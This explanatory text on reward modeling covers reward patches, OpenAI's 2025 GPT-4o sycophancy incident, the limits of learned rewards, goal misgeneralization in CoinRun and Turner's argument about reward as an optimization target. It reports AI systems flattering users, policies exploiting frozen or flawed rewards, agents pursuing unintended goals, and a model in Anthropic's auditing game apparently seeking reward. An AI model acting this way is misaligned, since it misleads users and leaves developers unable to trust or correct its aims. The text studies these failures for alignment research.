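The patched column overstates how well the method works because it shows the highest-scoring version of patching for each robot. In a separate test, all five strictness settings did worse than the unpatched reward on HalfCheetah and Ant. The results also varied widely between runs. For Ant, the standard deviation was 1,099 without patches and 594 with them.

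Patches can severely reduce performance. One combination of settings reduced Swimmer's return from 342 to 36 because it patched too many states just outside the demonstrated range, which left the robot with little reward to learn from. The regression test covers only the demonstrated states, but a robot that is still learning has to pass through others to reach them.

The researchers also added rules that the demonstrations didn't follow. When eight simulated four-legged robots shared a corridor, patches reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. Patches worked less well on an Ant task in which breaking the rules helped the robot earn reward. The robot still broke the rules 80% of the time, down from 88%, while its return rose from 2.9 to 5.2. Applying a strict penalty at every step reduced violations to 2%, but the robot barely moved and its return was 0.2. Most of these Ant runs stopped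 about halfway through the planned training.

When a program can check a rule instantly, checking it at every step is simpler than patching and usually enforces the rule better. Patches make more sense when judgments are slow, since a person might need minutes to review a state, while the program can apply a stored patch in less than half a millisecond. Malomgré and Simoens tested only rules that are quick to check, one kind of reward and simulated robots, so they haven't yet shown that patches save this time. Their patches also only lower the reward, so they can't help with behavior that the reward underrates.

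### What OpenAI did about a flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A week later, the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

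For example, suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on the signal from user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 1.5. If the user-rating signal counts for half, the honest answer wins 2 to 1.75. If it counts fully, the flattering answer wins 2.5 to 2. A developer could reverse that result by restoring the old weight, without collecting new labels. A developer who had mixed both kinds of feedback in one DPO dataset could reduce the weight of the pairs that came from user ratings. Either way, the policy would need retraining.

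OpenAI needed a faster remedy, so late on April 27 it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both steps changed the responses users got without correcting any reward.

The problem had also been hard to see in advance. OpenAI's offline tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. A patch for length or any other known flaw would have made no difference.

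Patching one flaw can also expose another. If a reward model overrates long answers by 1 point and bulleted lists by 0.6, removing the length bias leaves lists as the easiest way to earn undeserved reward. Huang and colleagues report that their method also works for formatting, but someone must first think to measure formatting.

### Changing the policy directly

Developers can sometimes get the effect of a reward patch without a reward model or any retraining. Suppose a policy is optimal for its old reward, and the developer wants to subtract a correction $b(y)$ from that reward. By the formula for the best policy, the new optimum is

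$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{-b(y)/\beta}$$

The correction doesn't use the old reward, so it also works for a DPO policy. In the three-answer example, the trained policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If C turns out to be overrated by 1 point and $\beta$ is 1, the developer multiplies its probability by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and rescales all three. The new probabilities are 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, the same as training on the corrected rewards of 0, 1 and 1 would give.

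For a real language model, a program could sample several answers and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{-b(y)/\beta}$. This approximates the new policy but takes extra computation for every question. It also fails if the old policy almost never gives a good answer, because the program can only pick from the answers it sampled.

Other edits apply to the model itself. Malomgré and Simoens took the idea for their patches from GRACE, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and stores local corrections to its output. A correction applies when the model's internal representation of an input is close to that of an input a developer has already corrected. This method suits a specific mistake, such as an outdated fact, better than a general habit like flattery, which can appear in answers to almost any question.

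Editing the policy is usually the quickest fix, but developers have to repeat the edit, or at least test it again, for every new model. A corrected reward model can help train the next policy, but so can a corrected set of comparisons or a DPO loss with a length penalty, so developers don't need a reward model to reuse a correction.

### When new preferences are worth buying

Replacing all 22,065 of *ODIN*'s comparisons would cost about $2,650 at 12 cents each. An engineer paid $100 an hour earns that much in less than four days. If a patch takes a week to design and test, collecting the comparisons again may be cheaper, especially for ordinary chat that anyone can judge. Patching is more likely to be cheaper when the judges are doctors or lawyers, or when each comparison takes an hour.

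Collecting new preferences is also better when the flaw can't be measured simply. A program can count characters, but it can't easily tell deserved praise from flattery. People can judge the difference if the developer shows them suitable pairs, such as an accurate answer and a more agreeable one that gives in to a user's mistake. Developers also need new judgments when their standards have changed in ways they can't write as a rule, or when the policy's answers have drifted so far that the reward model is unreliable in many ways.

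New labels can reintroduce the old flaw, though. If raters prefer long answers, another 22,000 comparisons under the same instructions will teach the same bias, and more thumbs-up ratings wouldn't have fixed GPT-4o's flattery. *ODIN* notes that collecting fresh preferences throughout training is costly and works only if developers can control the raters' biases. To control length bias, a developer could ask raters to compare answers of equal length or tell them to ignore padding.

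A developer can check whether a patch is good enough by buying a small number of new human judgments. The developer scores a large set of answers with the old and corrected rewards, picks 400 pairs that the two rank differently, and asks people which answer in each pair is better. At 12 cents per pair, this costs $48. If people agree with the corrected reward on 60% of the pairs, the patch is an improvement, at least for answers of that kind. If they split evenly, the patch has removed about as many correct rankings as wrong ones, and the developer can use the 400 new comparisons to start a better one.

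## Does an explicit reward model really separate aims from abilities?

An explicit reward model only partly separates aims from abilities. Developers can store it apart from the policy, but the reward often contains facts about the environment, the human judges, and the policy trained alongside it. Deployed policies also usually run without the reward model, so a policy can pursue a goal that the stored reward model would score poorly.

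### What supporters claim

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made an early case for separating aims from abilities in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach to getting an AI system to do what its user wants, a reward model learns what to achieve from people's feedback, and a policy learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They write, "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for."

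They also expect practical benefits. A user only has to judge the outcome of a long task, without knowing which of many actions produced it. Developers can check the reward model and the policy separately, and they can use a more capable agent in the same setup when a better learning algorithm becomes available.

Malomgré and Simoens want to keep the objective even longer, to avoid what they call "Alignment Waste", the loss of objectives that developers could have corrected and reused. Under their proposal, one institution could build and certify a reward model for medicine or law, and others could reuse it. If a system failed, engineers could use the stored reward to find out whether the objective or the training was at fault.

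These claims depend on different meanings of "separate".

| Kind of separation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Storage | Developers can copy, run and change the objective without the policy |
| Content | The reward contains no facts about one particular policy or environment |
| Control | The stored objective determines what the deployed system does |

An explicit reward model meets the storage requirement by construction, even if it started as a copy of the policy's language model and inherited that model's value biases. But the requirement is weak, because a frozen DPO policy and its reference model also give developers a reward they can copy and run. The larger claims depend on what the reward contains and what control it provides.

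### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

If a reward contains nothing specific to one policy, a new policy trained on it from scratch should learn the right behavior. McKinney and colleagues tested this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program that knew the true reward labeled 2,000 comparisons of short clips, with some random errors. The researchers alternated between training the reward model and a first policy for 50 rounds, then froze the reward and trained new, randomly initialized policies on it with the same learning algorithm.

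They varied the first policy's training from 1 million to 8 million total steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward. More training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

They suggest that the clips explain this. With 8 million steps, the first policy soon ran well, so most comparisons showed good running, whereas with 1 million the clips covered a wider range of quality. A new policy starts by moving badly, and a reward model trained on few examples of bad movement can't guide it well. The first policy presumably avoided this problem because it learned from earlier versions of the reward while it was still moving badly.

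A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms with a narrow gap between them. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The first policies mostly stayed there, which left few clips of the outside room, and the reward network sometimes gave high scores to cells in the outside room. Some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one.

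Averaging the learned rewards from several networks can help. Suppose the best inside cell has a learned reward of 2, and the 200 or so outside cells have random learned rewards with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one outside cell scores above 2 is about 99%. Averaging the rewards from five networks with independent errors lowers the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 0.1%. Real networks share some of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

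Such failures aren't inevitable. In another small grid, training the first policy for longer didn't hurt the new ones, and new policies trained on the repaired rewards from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did well on three tasks. But McKinney and colleagues argue that when a reward can't train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and only used the reward as a training aid.

Leike and colleagues describe a similar failure in Atari games. Researchers froze the best of several learned rewards and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score under the learned reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can correct the errors each policy exposes. Malomgré and Simoens recommend the opposite, learning the reward without involving a policy. Both approaches have drawbacks, since a reward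 that needs new corrections for every policy isn't a finished objective, and a policy may exploit a reward that developers freeze.

### Rewards that contain facts about the environment

The earlier oiled-table example showed that a Q-function mixes the reward with facts about the environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a stored reward can have the same problem.

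Suppose a robot in a hall should go to the kitchen. A green button opens the kitchen door and a red one opens the garage. One way to write the reward is to give 1 point for being in the kitchen. Another is to use the advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. With a discount of 0.9, the two rewards are:

| | Reward based on the room | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing green in the hall | 0 | 0 |
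| Pressing red in the hall | 0 | −0.9 |
| Being in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Being in the garage | 0 | 0 |

A robot trained on either reward presses green. If an electrician then swaps the wires so that green opens the garage, a robot newly trained on the room-based reward learns to press red, which earns a discounted total of 0.9, compared with 0 for green. A robot newly trained on the advantage still presses green, which earns 0, compared with −0.9 for red, and it ends up in the garage. The advantage was a good reward in the old building, but its values depended on the old wiring.

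Fu and colleagues prove that if a reward leads to optimal behavior no matter how the environment responds to actions, it can depend only on the current state. As a partial converse, they prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition, then a state-only reward that produces optimal behavior in one environment will do so in all environments.

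Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns from an expert's demonstrations. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's, while the policy trains to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier uses a score with two learned parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

$h$ accounts for expected future reward, and developers keep $g$ as the reward. Fu and colleagues report that policies trained on $g$ performed optimally or nearly optimally after the environment changed, while policies trained on rewards without this restriction failed.

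AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward throughout, a practice Malomgré and Simoens criticize, yet its rewards carried over to new environments. In this case, making the reward depend only on the state mattered more than learning it without a policy. But some aims concern actions. HalfCheetah's true reward, for example, subtracts points for large motor commands, and a reward based only on the robot's position and speed couldn't express that.

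When a chat answer counts as one action, there's no next state for the reward to depend on. But facts can still enter the reward through people's judgments. In the opening example, an annotator preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president. Users will still want correct answers after he leaves office, but a reward model that learned to favor his name will be out of date.

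### Why choices alone don't reveal aims

A learned reward also depends on assumptions about the people whose behavior it explains. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person's behavior as the result of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward and the planner.

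Suppose a woman takes the stairs every morning, although her building has an elevator. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Reward for stairs | Reward for elevator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the option with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the option with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs whatever the rewards are |

If the top row is right, an assistant that wants to help her should keep the stairs clear, but if the middle row is right, it should send her up in the elevator. Watching her in more buildings doesn't show which explanation is right, because each kind can fit whatever she does there.

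Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the top two rows are about equally simple. The bottom row is also simple, since it just repeats the observed behavior.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer. Because of anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for a product. A full account has to include the size of this effect for each kind of product and each person. Simplicity would therefore tend to favor the unrealistic explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments rather than a proof, and their other results assume a reasonable programming language.

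The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that people usually choose the worse answer, the predicted choices are identical. Nobody believes the reversed version, but we can't rule it out from the comparisons alone.

The same ambiguity matters more when both explanations are plausible. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. They may value the extra detail at 1 point, or they may place no value on it but mistake length for quality. Huang and colleagues' length correction treats the whole effect as bias. Another developer could treat it all as preference and fit the same choices equally well.

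Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a person's real aim and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what someone else wants, which suggests that they share such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest ones might be enough to learn the rest from data. An explicit reward model needs these assumptions as much as DPO does, so the reward it stores reflects a theory of how people choose as well as what they want.

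### Judging also takes ability

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. One of their examples is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route puzzle that Razin and colleagues later used to test implicit rewards. Leike and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions can be exceptions, because judging the answer may require working it out. They expect judging to become easier than answering once more if the user also asks for an explanation.

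Judging a result can still be hard, even when it is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues list results that people can't reliably judge without help, including machine code, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem would take time to appear. A reward model trained on poor judgments of such results would learn the judges' mistakes along with their aims.

Their proposed solution is recursive reward modeling. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge. That agent then helps people judge the next agent, which does a harder task. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, developers might first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and track character development. The reward for the novel would then depend partly on the assistants' abilities. If none of them checked whether the ending made sense, the novel-writing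 agent could write any ending without losing reward.

As developers repeat the process, people do a smaller share of the judging. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next. Six years later, in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) still described supervising AI on hard tasks as a problem for everyone to solve.

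A reward model therefore has abilities of its own. It may be able to recognize a valid proof without being able to write one. This division is useful, but it is between two abilities, judging and doing, so it doesn't separate aims from abilities.

### A correct reward can produce the wrong goal

Even if the reward is exactly right, the policy can learn to pursue something else that also earned reward during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in four simple games. In each, they trained agents with PPO on many levels and then changed one feature of the game.

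| Game | During training | During the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
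| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The CoinRun agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for reaching the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "run right" led to the same reward, so the reward didn't show which one was intended. The agent's abilities carried over to the new levels in the test, where it still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but the intended goal didn't carry over. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

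The last game shows that the wrong goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly in training. Keys were useful only for opening chests, and they were scarce in training, so an agent that eagerly collected them did well. When keys were plentiful, the same habit wasted time.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents go for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent came to pursue the coin after further learning in the test levels, without any reward information from them. Varied training helped less in the maze, where agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

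Saying that an agent has the wrong goal also requires an assumption about its planner. The CoinRun agent's goal might be to get the coin, and it might be very bad at finding it. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on whether the agent's behavior is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary policy. They accept that several goals can fit the same behavior. The agent could have been running toward a tall wall instead of running right, for example, though further tests favored running right.

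These experiments used small networks playing simple games. They show that a network trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

In 2022, Alex Turner offered a more general reason to doubt that developers can infer a policy's aims from its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza if that were the only way to get the reward.

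His argument depends on how training uses the reward. In a simple policy gradient method, each action changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $R$ is the reward that followed. The reward controls the size and direction of the change. It need not appear anywhere in the policy's input, and a policy that has finished training can run without it. When the CoinRun agent reaches the coin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it there, and those may have been about running right.

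One objection is that this argument applies to too few systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that search for high-reward actions before they act. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the environment. These methods include PPO, the usual algorithm in classic RLHF.

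Distinguishing the training algorithm from the policy resolves part of the disagreement. The algorithm looks for policies that earn a lot of reward, but the policy it finds may aim at something else. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the measure of success used in learning from the states an agent tries to reach. Some agents stop learning when deployed and only choose actions, but if an agent keeps learning while it acts, the reward can still change its aims.

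Turner's argument also doesn't rule out a policy learning to seek reward, as the model in Anthropic's auditing game apparently did. If a policy does pursue the stored reward, the developer can learn its aim by studying the reward model, including its errors. Otherwise, the developer could understand the reward model perfectly and still not know the policy's aim.

### Systems that consult the reward when they act

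The stored objective controls behavior more directly when the system uses it to choose actions, as in best-of-n selection. Leike and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of several plans and compares those results with the reward model. In CoinRun, such an agent could predict that one plan reaches the coin and another misses it, even if the coin had always been at the right end in training. If developers corrected the reward, the agent could choose new plans without first trying them in the environment.

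Planning might also let an agent avoid a disaster it has never experienced, if the reward model gives the imagined disaster a low score. Leike and colleagues add that an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward has no incentive to change that reward. Malomgré and Simoens propose a similar approach for language models, in which a reward model scores lines of reasoning as the language model writes them and cuts off the bad ones.

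The policy still matters if it supplies the options. Suppose a CoinRun policy usually runs past the coin, collecting it in only one attempt out of 20. If a program simulates 16 attempts and keeps the best, at least one will collect the coin 56% of the time.

Consulting the reward during planning also gives its errors more influence. A policy trained on a flawed reward may never learn to exploit a particular flaw, but a planner can search directly for plans that do. Giving the stored objective more control therefore helps only where the objective is accurate on the plans the system considers.

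### What partial separation still allows

A reward model can be useful without completely separating aims from abilities. It can label answers or rank policies even if it would fail to train a new policy from scratch, because these uses may stay closer to the data it was trained on. Developers who want to reuse it for training can first test it as McKinney and colleagues recommend, by training a new policy on the frozen reward model and having people judge the result.

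Leike and colleagues also anticipated that a policy might not pursue its reward. They use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the stored reward and the one the policy seems to pursue, and they list possible causes such as too little exploration or training that stalls early. They suggest adjusting the reward to a policy's weaknesses, for example to steer the policy away from unsafe states before it reaches them. That may produce a better policy, but it puts facts about that policy into the reward, which makes the reward less suitable for the next policy.

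The gap is hard to measure exactly, because inferring the policy's reward from its behavior requires assuming something about how it plans. But developers can look for disagreements, for example by moving the coin to the middle of the level and comparing the policy's choice with a learned reward model's scores.

| Reward model scores higher | Policy goes to | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | The coin | None on this test |
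| The coin | The right end | The policy learned another goal |
| The right end | The right end | The reward model learned the wrong objective |
| The right end | The coin | The reward model is wrong, and the policy doesn't follow it |

A DPO policy can't grade itself, so its developer would need people, an AI judge or a separate reward model to notice that it had learned a goal other than the intended one.

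A stored reward helps with this diagnosis only if it captures the intended goal. In CoinRun, the game's program supplied the reward, but a reward model trained on comparisons from the original levels could have confused the coin with the right end of the level, just as the policy did, because the coin was always there. Michaud and colleagues' reward network made this kind of mistake when it learned to reward the absence of a visible goal. For a reward model to reveal the policy's mistakes, developers therefore need to train it on some situations missing from the policy's training, such as levels with the coin in the middle.

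Alignment Waste is also less complete than the name suggests, because a DPO developer who moves to a new architecture can reuse the comparisons and any corrections made to them. The comparisons contain the judges' biases and whatever facts the judges relied on, but not the errors of a particular reward network.
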